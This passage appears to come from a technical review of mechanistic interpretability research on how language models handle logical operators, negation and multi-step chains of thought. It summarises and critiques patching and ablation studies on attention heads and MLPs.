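When Chen and colleagues patched single tokens, patching the operators had almost no effect. This doesn't show that the models ignore "and" and "or", because the operator is usually the same in both prompts. A typical pair compares "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is" with the same prompt but with B True, so copying the vector at "or" from one run to the other mostly replaces "or" with "or". That vector might also have contained information about B, since the facts come first, but the result suggests that little of this information passes through the operator.

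In 19,808 of the 20,000 pairs, only a fact changes. In the other 192, the researchers changed the expression instead, because its truth value doesn't depend on the facts, as with "A or ¬A". These pairs are too few to affect the averages much. Removing information from the whole expression did hurt the models' performance, but an expression contains variables as well as operators.

A better test keeps the facts the same and changes the operator. Hong and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-2-27B, the largest of their three models, using problems in which P is true and Q is false. If the rule is "P or Q implies R", the proof should cite P, whose truth is enough to establish R. If the rule is "P and Q implies R", the proof should cite Q, whose falsehood is enough to block the rule.

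Patching between these two versions again revealed heads that move information and heads that decide, along with heads 23.13 and 23.31. The last two attend to the "and" or "or" in the rule the question is about, and they had the strongest direct effects on the deciding heads. Two earlier heads, 20.16 and 22.13, also attend to the operator and feed into them. This comes closer to a direct test than any of the experiments on operator heads in arithmetic.

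However, changing the operator in these problems always changes the letter that the proof should cite. Heads 23.13 and 23.31 also attend to the relevant facts, so their outputs might represent the chosen letter rather than the operator. To test this, a head's output could be copied from an "and" problem in which P is false and Q is true into an "or" problem in which P is true and Q is false. Both proofs start with P. The model should become more likely to cite the false fact, Q, if the head passes on the operator, but should still cite P if the head passes on the chosen letter.

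Hong and colleagues say that limited computing power made their analysis of the 27B model less exhaustive than the others. They found no comparable operator heads in Gemma-2-9B, but they analysed that model only on rules with "or", which it handled better than rules with "and". The analysis therefore did not require the model to distinguish the two operators.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on formulas that join X and Y with "and" or "or", with an optional "not" before each variable and before the whole formula. Each variable can be true or false, so there are 2³ × 2 × 2² = 64 possible inputs. The model learned to answer all of them correctly.

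The researchers considered two methods that the model might use. It could evaluate the part in brackets and then apply the outer "not", or it could use De Morgan's laws to turn ¬(¬X and Y) into X or ¬Y. They searched the residual stream for directions that represent each method's intermediate quantities, such as the value of ¬X. For example, "¬X and Y" is false when X and Y are both true. If they found the right directions for ¬X, copying the activations along them from a run in which X is false should change the answer to true.

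In layer 10 of 12, no single quantity in the reported comparisons passed this test perfectly on more than about half of the inputs. Using two quantities, each for a different set of inputs, raised the figure to 88% in one case. One was the operator in front of X, and the other was the value of X after the model had applied both that operator and the outer one. This suggests that the model works through the formula at different speeds for different inputs.

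Even so, the method assigned inputs to quantities according to which copies had worked, so one would expect a combination to do better than a single quantity. The subspaces had 256 dimensions, four times the number of inputs, which makes a chance fit more likely. Pîslar and colleagues also searched the residual stream as a whole, so their results don't identify any operator heads.

### Choosing premises and rules in a written deduction

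These experiments all examine a model before it writes anything, or while it writes a single-step proof. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies longer deductions. For example, suppose A, F and K are known, one rule derives D from A, and another derives E from F and K together. At each step, the model writes the premises it will use, then the rule, then the new fact.

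When Nguyen and colleagues gave four models the correct deductions, the models assigned the lowest probabilities to tokens that involved choosing which premise to use, whether to add another, or which rule to apply. The researchers therefore built pairs of prompts for each choice and patched individual heads in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Patching at the changed facts or rules identifies heads that read this information, and patching at the token just before the choice identifies heads that determine the choice.

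The heads that read information were in earlier layers. Patching the strongest 3% of heads for each decision restored nearly all of the normal preference for the right premise or rule, and roughly 60 to 85% for the decision to stop adding premises. In Llama-3.1, a single head restored about 30% of the preference for the right rule. Some heads contributed to several decisions. For example, head 17.24 helped select both premises and rules, so it isn't specialised for either. The strongest reading heads usually restored much less, probably because several heads read the same information.

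The decision to stop comes close to testing what "and" means. In one version of a problem, a rule that requires only A applies. In the other, that rule no longer applies, but a rule that requires both A and a second known fact does, so the model should name another premise. Both versions contain the two-premise rule, with different letters, so the heads must respond to whether its conditions are met, not merely to its presence. However, the pairs do not replace "and" with "or".

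Nguyen and colleagues also set the strongest reading and decision heads for all three choices to zero, about 3% of each model's heads. The share of correct steps on their own problems fell almost to zero, while removing random heads in the same layers caused a much smaller drop. The parts that Li and Subramani found for Boolean logic mattered little more than a random set, so the heads for written deductions seem to matter more to their task than those parts do to Boolean logic.

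Those ablations may also have removed a more general ability to read the prompt. With ordinary written reasoning, accuracy on ProntoQA, a true-or-false test, fell to nearly zero, which is worse than guessing. In one failed example, the model could no longer use the information in the problem. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell less than scores on the logic tests, but not negligibly. Nguyen and colleagues also note that setting heads to zero can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the heads' normal function. The patching results are therefore better evidence for the individual decisions than the drop in accuracy is.

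## How models process the word "not", from 2022

To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model has to avoid "frog", although the word "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely. It could do this by suppression, promoting animals in general and then lowering the scores of amphibians. Researchers had reason to expect suppression because they had already found attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the scores of the words they attend to.

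### Heads that lower a word's score

Wang and colleagues found two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10, using their prompts about John giving Mary a drink. Both heads attend to "Mary", the right answer, and lower its score, so the researchers called them "negative name movers". With the sign of their output reversed, these heads passed the copying test for name movers 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers guessed that the heads make the model less confident in its answers, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

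McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's score as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers kept only this behaviour in the head's direct output, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

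None of these prompts depends on a "not". Head 10.7 responds to a word that the model is about to repeat, and "negative" describes only the sign of its contribution. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a similar head in GPT-2 medium lowers the score of the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identified both negative name movers in GPT-2 small from their weights alone, but found that they also implement many other relations, so suppressing names may not be their only function.

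*Forbidden Facts* (2023) tested something closer to negation by forbidding Llama-2 to use a particular word. The ten most important heads gave that word about 20% of their attention on average. Heads that suppressed the word attended to it more when it was also the right answer, so they too seem to respond partly to what the model is about to write.

### Building "not amphibian"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou and colleagues compared suppression with an alternative they call construction. In construction, the model forms a single representation of the phrase "not amphibian", which then promotes words such as "mammal".

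The study used 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. In the amphibian example, the prompt with "not" should lead to "dog", and the one with "indeed" should lead to "frog". The study traced the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and it describes the mechanism in Llama as having three stages.

First, attention in the early layers moves information about "not" to the end of the negated phrase, here "amphibian". By layer 4, a linear classifier on the residual stream at that position could distinguish negated from un-negated prompts almost perfectly. However, the classifier might only be distinguishing "not" from "indeed". The researchers also intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so they didn't test whether the model needs this information at "amphibian".

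Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give causal evidence for a similar route in Gemma 3 12B. On questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", they replaced what "the capital of" receives from "not" with the corresponding activations from the un-negated question. Doing this in layers 8 to 11 moved the model's preference 15.1% of the way back to its un-negated value. Doing the same to the direct path from "not" to the last token moved it only 1.3% of the way.

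A model also has to work out which words "not" applies to, which seems harder than noticing the word. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors from activations on worked examples and inserted them when the prompt had no examples. On the task of finding the negation word, the vectors recovered up to about 90% of the answers that GPT-J had got right with examples, and 80% for Qwen3-4B. They recovered only 0 to 50% when the task was to mark the words the negation applies to. Part of the difference may come from the answer format, since the second task often requires several words.

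In the second stage, attention around layer 14 carries the result to the last token of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this with attention-sink ablation, which lets the last token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they ablated attention around layer 14, and path patching pointed to the same layers. The logit lens suggested that attention there promotes "solid" when the prompt says "not gas", "inland" for "not located near the ocean" and "America" for "not in Asia".

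Finally, MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 promote specific answers. For example, a sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe" on a prompt about operating systems that are not open source.

### Construction or suppression?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Llama uses both mechanisms but relies more on construction. They used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to examine the ten tokens that attention promoted most in each of layers 10 to 18. It identified at least one token related to the negated meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of examples. In just over 30% of examples, it identified a token related to the original concept among those with the lowest scores. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14.

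These figures are weak evidence about which mechanism matters more. With ten tokens from each of nine layers, the labelling model had 90 chances to find a match in each example. Its instructions also allowed loose matches, as their sample reasoning accepts "Remaining" as a sign of "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues report no control for how often it would find matches in prompts without negation or in prompts about something else. Even accurate labels would show only how many examples fit each mechanism, not how much each mechanism affected the answer. A small drop in the score of "frog" could matter more than a large rise in the score of "mammal".

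The evidence from individual features is also limited. The researchers inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 examples and found 13 interpretable features that promote suitable answers, in eight of the examples. Their prompts cover only explicit negation, such as "not" and "cannot", and not words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody".

### Why models still answer "frog"

A model can respond to "not" and still give the wrong answer. Suppose "frog" scores 6 points higher than "dog" on the un-negated prompt and 1 point higher on the negated one. "Not" has moved the preference 5 points towards "dog", but "frog", the wrong answer, still scores higher. In all six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, "not" moved the preference in the right direction in more than 95% of pairs, but the right answer scored higher on only 45 to 58% of negated prompts.

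| Model | Pairs that shift the right way (%) | Accuracy on negated prompts (%) | Accuracy with late attention disabled (%) | Layers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 97.4 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 to 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.0 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 to 28 |
| Qwen3 | 95.2 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 to 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 97.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 to 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 95.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 to 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 97.8 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 to 32 |

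In saved versions of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. This pattern fits a learned bias towards the un-negated answer better than it fits guessing, which could also produce accuracy near 50%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to "shortcut" heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". Disabling the late attention layers improved accuracy in every model. Those layers had helped only on prompts without negation, and only slightly.

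The researchers chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure the improvement, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. They also disabled attention in whole layers, so the results don't show which heads are responsible. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention can't be the only problem.

### Too much support or too little correction

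Newer models make similar mistakes. Yoon and colleagues built more than 105,000 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, each pair containing a question and its negated version. When a model had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. Some of the negated questions are odd enough that a model might treat the "not" as a typo, and this test can't distinguish that from a failure to process negation.

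In Gemma 3 12B, they found three changes when the model successfully switched to another answer:

- Some heads attend less to "Spain", and so retrieve less support for "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Some MLP neurons promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris".

These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. If the candidate they promote most is the answer that the question rules out, the model is more likely to repeat it. The neurons therefore don't represent "not Madrid" as that construction requires. Differences between the prompts may explain some of the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues, since "not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, while "not the capital of Spain" has no natural opposite.

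Restoring 256 of these neurons to the values they have without negation moved the model's preference 24.7% of the way back towards the original answer, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. When the researchers doubled the changes that negation causes in the same neurons, the log probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06, so in this test the neurons worked mainly by suppressing the original answer.

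Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model fails when its correction is too weak. In a sample of questions where Gemma always repeated its answer, doubling the neurons' changes reduced repetition to 58.6%. This result is compatible with the shortcut account, because a model can switch answers either when the correction grows or when support for the original answer shrinks.

A test of direct prohibitions also suggests that models correct only weakly for "not". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use the word that best answered each of 2,500 prompts. On prompts where the model would otherwise have used the word with a probability of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered that probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it didn't. Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a model that writes the word must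 have given it a high probability.

Where the model attended didn't explain the failures. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Failures differed from successes only in the last six layers, where the MLPs pushed harder towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it less. Late attention therefore helped the model comply, whereas in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues it favoured the wrong answer.

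*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that telling a model not to mention a word can make that word more likely. Disabling heads one at a time showed that about 27% of them made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely. But the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word, so some of the increase may come simply from the word appearing in the prompt.

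### Is there a "negation head"?

Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for individual heads that process negation in GPT-2 small. They compared the probability of the same target word $t$ after an affirmative and a negated beginning:

$$\text{score} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated}).$$

Researchers copied activations from affirmative sentences into negated ones, which pointed to a few influential heads in layers 4 to 6, especially heads 5.11 and 4.4. Setting the outputs of the most influential heads to zero raised the score for all five forms of negation tested on the researchers' own sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", but lowered it from 0.762 to 0.755 on a second test set, xNot360. Removing random heads had little effect on either test set.

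The fall on xNot360 is tiny. The target went from about 2.14 times as likely after the affirmative beginning to about 2.13 times. xNot360 is also poorly suited to this kind of test. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) built it from templates in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs*, and the sentences negate each other in only 180 of the 360 pairs, although Mofael and colleagues describe it as 360 naturally occurring pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included the other pairs because a sentence can contain "not" without negating the other one. For example, "If I do not study hard, I will not pass the bar exam" is not the negation of "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam".

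The meaning of a higher score is also unclear. Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure to process negation. But if the target is the word that makes the affirmative sentence true, a positive score is the correct response, since "France" should be less likely after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of". To explain the opposite results, they suggest that removing the heads helps the model respect "not" in their templates. This fits the second reading, since the score rose there, but by their own definition a higher score means that the model got worse.

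The experiments therefore show that heads such as 5.11 influence what GPT-2 small predicts after some negated phrases, but not whether they help it process negation, so "negation head" is too strong a label. The label fits head 31.13 in Gemma 3 12B somewhat better, because its attention to words like "Spain" falls from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model successfully handles a negated question. But its usual role seems to be retrieving facts, and restoring what it normally takes from those words moved the model's preference only 0.8% of the way back to the original answer.

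## Heads that carry a chain of thought forward, from 2024

Most of the experiments on numbers, operators and negation examined a single prediction. In a chain of thought, the model also has to track which step it is on and use what it has already written.

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied a simple version of this problem. A model goes through a list of inputs one at a time and keeps a running result, the state. At each step it needs the last state, the next input and a rule $F$ for combining them:

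$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t).$$

In running parity, for example, the state is 1 if the input so far contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so an input of 1 flips the state and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1.

A transformer that has to give the final state immediately must process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, which generally gets harder as the list grows. If it writes out every state, it only has to apply the rule once per token.

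### Two heads and a subtraction

The circuit that Cabannes and colleagues call an iteration head needs two layers with one attention head each. In the example, the inputs are at positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input marker is at position 5, and the states start at position 6. (The example omits the token that begins the real sequences and names the task.) Suppose the model has written the first two states and is processing the second, at position 7, to produce the third.

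1. The first head attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first MLP helps to calculate 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, so the third input is next.
3. The second head attends to position 3 and copies the input there, a 1.
4. The second MLP combines this input with the last state, also a 1, and the model writes 0.

No head has to fetch the last state, because it is the token the model is currently processing and is already in the residual stream. The same four operations produce every state:

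| Current token (position) | Input to fetch | Last state | Next input | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End marker (5) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (6) | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (7) | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (8) | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An "iteration head" is therefore a pattern across two heads and two MLPs. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, gives the example of an iteration head that attends to "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". That example sounds more like a successor head, since the heads in this circuit look up the next input and an MLP does the updating.

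Cabannes and colleagues designed the circuit on paper, then found that small transformers learned it when trained on parity and on copying a list. The attention patterns barely changed with the numbers in the list, so the heads were finding inputs by position. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers allowed only the attention connections the circuit needs, but it fell almost to chance when they blocked the first head's attention to the end marker or the second head's attention to the next input.

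They also separated the heads' role of fetching inputs from the rule applied to those inputs. When they retrained only the second MLP of a list-copying network on parity, the network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The heads could stay unchanged because both tasks need the same input at each step. In other cases, the second head's value and output matrices computed part of the rule.

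Few claims about specialised heads have evidence this complete. But these networks have only one head per layer, so no duplicate can take over when a researcher disables a head.

### When networks learn the pattern

Cabannes and colleagues measured how often the pattern appears by counting how frequently each head put more than half of its attention on the expected token. The first head nearly always learned to attend to the end marker, except when all the training lists were very short. The second head was less consistent, particularly in networks with small residual streams, which had difficulty with the subtraction. In some of these networks, the first head got around this by copying each input to the next position, so the second head could get the input it needed while attending only to every other position.

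Parity doesn't require an iteration head. A network can add up all the 1s and check whether the total is odd, which was easier for some small networks than writing out the states. A one-layer transformer, which cannot contain the two-layer circuit, also learned to write correct states for parity.

A second task offered fewer such shortcuts. The network had to multiply the state by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 11. The order of the inputs matters. Starting from 0, the inputs 2 then 3 give 4, while 3 then 2 give 3. Networks learned this task faster than parity. After 200 epochs on it, a network needed fewer than 30 more to learn parity, whereas networks trained only on parity took about 1,000. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity is slow to learn because its many possible solutions pull the weights in different directions.

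They suggest that code and mathematics in the training data may give large models similar reusable circuits. That is plausible, but the circuit would need changes. Their networks add learned position vectors to the residual stream, and heads can copy these vectors. Llama models instead encode position by rotating queries and keys, so they have no such vectors to copy. Steps in ordinary prose also vary in length, so a model can't find the next premise by subtracting positions. It might instead use the boundaries between steps, which later studies examined.

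### Several routes to the same word

A few months earlier, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) had studied written reasoning in a much larger model, Llama-2-7B, in *How to think step-by-step*. They used ProntoQA problems, which are about invented creatures, so the model can't answer from memory. For example, if tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, is Max bright? After seeing some solved examples, the model writes out its reasoning. It restates that Max is a lempus and that all lempuses are tumpuses, and infers that Max is a tumpus. It then repeats that tumpuses are bright and concludes that Max is bright.

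Dutta and colleagues divided this answer into ten subtasks of three kinds: deciding what to write next, copying a statement from the question, and inferring a new one. The sets of heads used for the three kinds overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected each kind to have its own. The heads selected for inference could handle all ten subtasks when the other heads' outputs were replaced by averages. Keeping about 400 of the model's 1,024 heads preserved more than 90% of its accuracy. That is far more than the six heads that were enough for addition in Llama-3-8B, but a whole written deduction is a much bigger task.

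Dutta and colleagues found that the heads' behaviour changed around layer 16, halfway through the model. They used the logit lens to see which word each head's output favoured, and checked whether that word followed the current one anywhere in the prompt. In the early layers it seldom did, and they attribute these heads' outputs to word associations from pretraining. In the later layers it did so increasingly often, and every head that wrote the answer to a subtask was in this half.

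Part of this shift could come from the lens, which often fails to decode early layers. An experiment without the lens gives some support for the shift. Probes trained to tell whether the prompt linked two creatures were most accurate at layers 10 to 15, so heads had apparently connected the creatures by then. But only nonlinear probes succeeded, and such probes can learn part of a task themselves.

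Dutta and colleagues found that several heads wrote the same answer at once, using different parts of the context. For example, after "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a", the next word, "tumpus", is in both the question and the text the model has just written. They traced the answer backwards from the heads that wrote it to the tokens that earlier heads attended to. For the inferences, some routes led to the model's own earlier steps, while for some other subtasks they led mainly to the question. A few routes led to the solved examples, where the same invented word had a different role, but these routes became less common as the answer went on.

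The researchers left all the routes intact because disabling one might have activated a backup, so they can't say how much each route contributed. If the model can take "tumpus" straight from the question, it may not depend on the step it has just written, even though some of its heads attend to it.

### Neurons for the current state

In Cabannes and colleagues' circuit, the state is a single written token. *Opening the Black Box* reports that some neurons in later MLPs correspond to particular states of a problem, and that together they form a circuit that updates with each new step. A finite-state automaton is a system with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. An automaton for parity would have two states, "odd so far" and "even so far".

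A neuron that responds to the last written token is easily mistaken for one that tracks the state. In running parity, the two always respond alike because the token is the state. They differ when a model describes the same situation in different words, because a state neuron should respond the same way to each description.

The survey also describes models that solved complex reasoning tasks while writing only dots. The dots gave the models more computation but didn't record intermediate results, so any such results must have been in the models' activations.

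### Labelling heads by kind of step

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to sort heads by the kind of reasoning they support. They used GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones and label each with one of eight functions, including retrieval, calculation and logical reasoning. People then checked the results. Six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families answered the smaller questions in order, with the earlier ones and their answers in the prompt.

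For each answer, Ma and colleagues used another language model to choose the five most important tokens, then averaged every head's output over them. They trained a classifier to predict the function from these averages and ranked the heads by how much they contributed to each prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they identified 59 of the 1,024 heads for calculation and 139 for inference.

The labels may partly reflect the wording of the answers. Answers to calculation questions contain numbers, so a head that responds only to digits could help the classifier recognise calculation. Ma and colleagues therefore suppressed the labelled heads and compared the damage with that from suppressing the same number of random heads. Their "accuracy" in this test is the share of answers that stayed similar to the model's original answers, whether or not the original answers were right.

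| Answers that stayed similar (%), random heads / labelled heads suppressed | Retrieval | Calculation | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 / 8.2 | 83.1 / 66.2 | 54.7 / 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.5 / 17.1 | 69.7 / 80.1 | 76.6 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3 / 38.2 | 60.2 / 53.2 | 20.3 / 21.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 79.4 / 21.8 | 36.3 / 16.9 | 42.2 / 26.6 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 69.4 / 15.3 | 43.8 / 43.8 | 29.7 / 0.0 |

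Retrieval heads mattered far more than random heads in all five of these models. The results for calculation heads are much weaker, and in Llama-3.2-3B suppressing random heads did more damage than suppressing calculation heads. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing random heads changed about 80% of the answers on logical reasoning, which makes any specialisation hard to detect.

Heads labelled for one function may also be needed for others. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the heads for recalling knowledge had little effect on retrieval. But when the retrieval heads were suppressed, only 33.3% of answers on knowledge recall stayed similar, compared with 38.4% when the recall heads were suppressed. On a second similarity score, suppressing the recall heads had the larger effect. Retrieval heads may well serve many kinds of step, since almost any step has to find something in the text before it.

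Ma and colleagues also measured accuracy on 100 word problems from GSM8K. Suppressing the calculation heads lowered accuracy from 82% to 38% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 34% in Qwen3-8B, though they report no random control for this test. In one example with a pair of equations, the impaired model still followed a sensible method for eliminating a variable but wrote that 4 × 27 was 100. Strengthening the calculation heads increased the number of correct answers by at most two in any model.

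### Copying a reasoning run into a direct answer

Another approach looks for information that a model holds internally after reasoning but lacks when it answers directly. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used this approach on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 32 word problems from SVAMP. They ran each problem once with a worked example that showed the steps and once with an example that gave only the answer. They then copied head outputs from each token of the written reasoning into the answer-only run, just after "The answer is".

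Copying one head at a time produced no meaningful shift, so Dura and colleagues grouped the source tokens by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and patched them all together. They measured how far the next-token predictions still differed from those of the reasoning run, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.693. They also compared the correct answer's lead over its strongest alternative in the two runs and measured how much of the difference the patch recovered, selecting heads separately for this measure.

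| Activations copied into the direct run | Difference from the reasoning run | Lead recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0 |
| From the same question | 0.242 | 17.8 |
| From a different question | 0.259 | 9.6 |
| Random | 0.402 | −0.3 |

Activations from a different question brought the predictions almost as close to the reasoning run as those from the same question, but recovered only about half as much of the correct answer's lead. Activations from a different question can't supply the right numbers, so part of what the patch transfers must be more general, such as a tendency to answer as the model does after reasoning. The extra benefit from the same question might come from the answer itself, which the model may already have worked out by the later tokens of its reasoning.

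The comparison with random activations is biased towards the real ones. Dura and colleagues selected the heads for each question by their effect on that same question, which favours the method with more options. For each head, they could choose from several real activations, one for each part of speech, but only one random activation.

They next set the selected heads to zero. The table gives the results for the sets chosen by the first measure.

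| Heads set to zero | Bare equations (% correct) | Direct answers (% correct) | Written reasoning (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 31.3 | 65.6 |
| Selected with the same question | 9.4 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Selected with a different question | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Selected with random activations | 18.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Chosen at random | 34.4 | 15.6 | 37.5 |

The model needs the selected heads for bare equations as well as for written reasoning. Without them, it sometimes left out the phrase that introduces the answer or mixed up the problem with the worked example. Heads selected with random activations were nearly as important, which suggests that the method partly finds heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Each of the 32 problems is worth about 3 percentage points, so the gap between 0.0% and 12.5% is only four problems.

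Patching by Dura and colleagues supports the claim that no single head is enough to reproduce the benefit of reasoning in this model. They conclude more broadly that no single head carries the benefit, but they never removed heads one at a time. If several heads combine as an AND gate, each could be essential even though patching any one alone would not reproduce the benefit. Yu and Ananiadou removed individual heads in Llama-7B and found that losing a single head more than halved accuracy on addition. A head can therefore be essential for one operation within a step even if no head carries the whole chain forward.

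## What happens at the boundaries between reasoning steps, from 2025

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering, often thousands of tokens for one problem. Subtracting positions, as an iteration head does, wouldn't work on such text, but the ends of steps might help instead. By the time a model reaches a full stop or a blank line, it has processed the whole step and can store information about it there for later steps to use. But these tokens may also be attention sinks, like BERT's separators, so activity there may reflect the argument or only the layout of the text.

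### Receiver heads

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads whose attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model with 48 layers of 40 heads, trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. They analysed 20 of the model's solutions, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each.

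For every head, they averaged the attention weights between all the tokens of one sentence and all the tokens of another. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from later sentences, leaving out those that followed closely. If the scores are $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with mean $\bar a$, their kurtosis is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2\right)^2}.$$

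The fourth power gives extra weight to large deviations, so kurtosis is high when a few sentences score far above the rest. It is about 8.1 if one sentence in ten gets all the attention, but only 1 if five of the ten share it equally. Bogdan and colleagues called heads that concentrate their attention on a few sentences "receiver heads". Kurtosis doesn't depend on the total amount of attention, so a head could rank highly even if most of its attention goes to a sink elsewhere.

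Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The top 16 heads also attended strongly to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Many ordinary heads therefore attend strongly to those sentences too.

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to calculations. For example, one problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits. It then proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the right answer, 19.

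To measure how much such a sentence matters, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. They compared the two sets, counting only continuations in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. The proposal to convert to decimal affected the final answer more than any other sentence in that solution. Across all the solutions, the rank correlation between a sentence's attention from receiver heads and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22. A sentence's position also affects its attention score, because later sentences have more competitors for attention but are closer to the sentences that can attend to them.

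Receiver heads may not come from reasoning training. On the same solutions, the most favoured sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning version of Qwen-14B as in its base version, but the same comparison for a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no difference.

The researchers then ablated receiver heads and, as a control, the same number of other heads in the same layers. They tested the model on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

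| Heads ablated (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads (%) | Accuracy without control heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 256 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

Ablating 128 receiver heads or 128 other heads made no significant difference. The gap between the two conditions was statistically significant at 512 heads, but by then the model had lost more than a quarter of its heads and did badly in both. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than other heads as a group, but the experiment gives no evidence that any particular one is necessary.

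### Sentences or full stops

Averaging attention over each sentence hides which tokens receive it. Suppose a head puts half of its attention on a sentence's full stop and none on its other tokens. The sentence would score 0.1 if it had 5 tokens, but 0.02 if it had 25. If sentences that state plans or doubts are usually shorter than those that contain calculations, a head that responds only to punctuation would seem to attend more to plans and doubts.

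*Think in Sentences* (2026) reports that when a model's text contains an explicit delimiter after each sentence, the last token of a sentence attends much more to these delimiters than to other tokens or ordinary punctuation. The delimiters mainly improved multi-step reasoning rather than factual recall. The paper interprets them as signposts that organise the flow of information, but they could also be attention sinks, since they attract a lot of attention and have no meaning of their own. Blocking attention to the delimiters would help distinguish these explanations.

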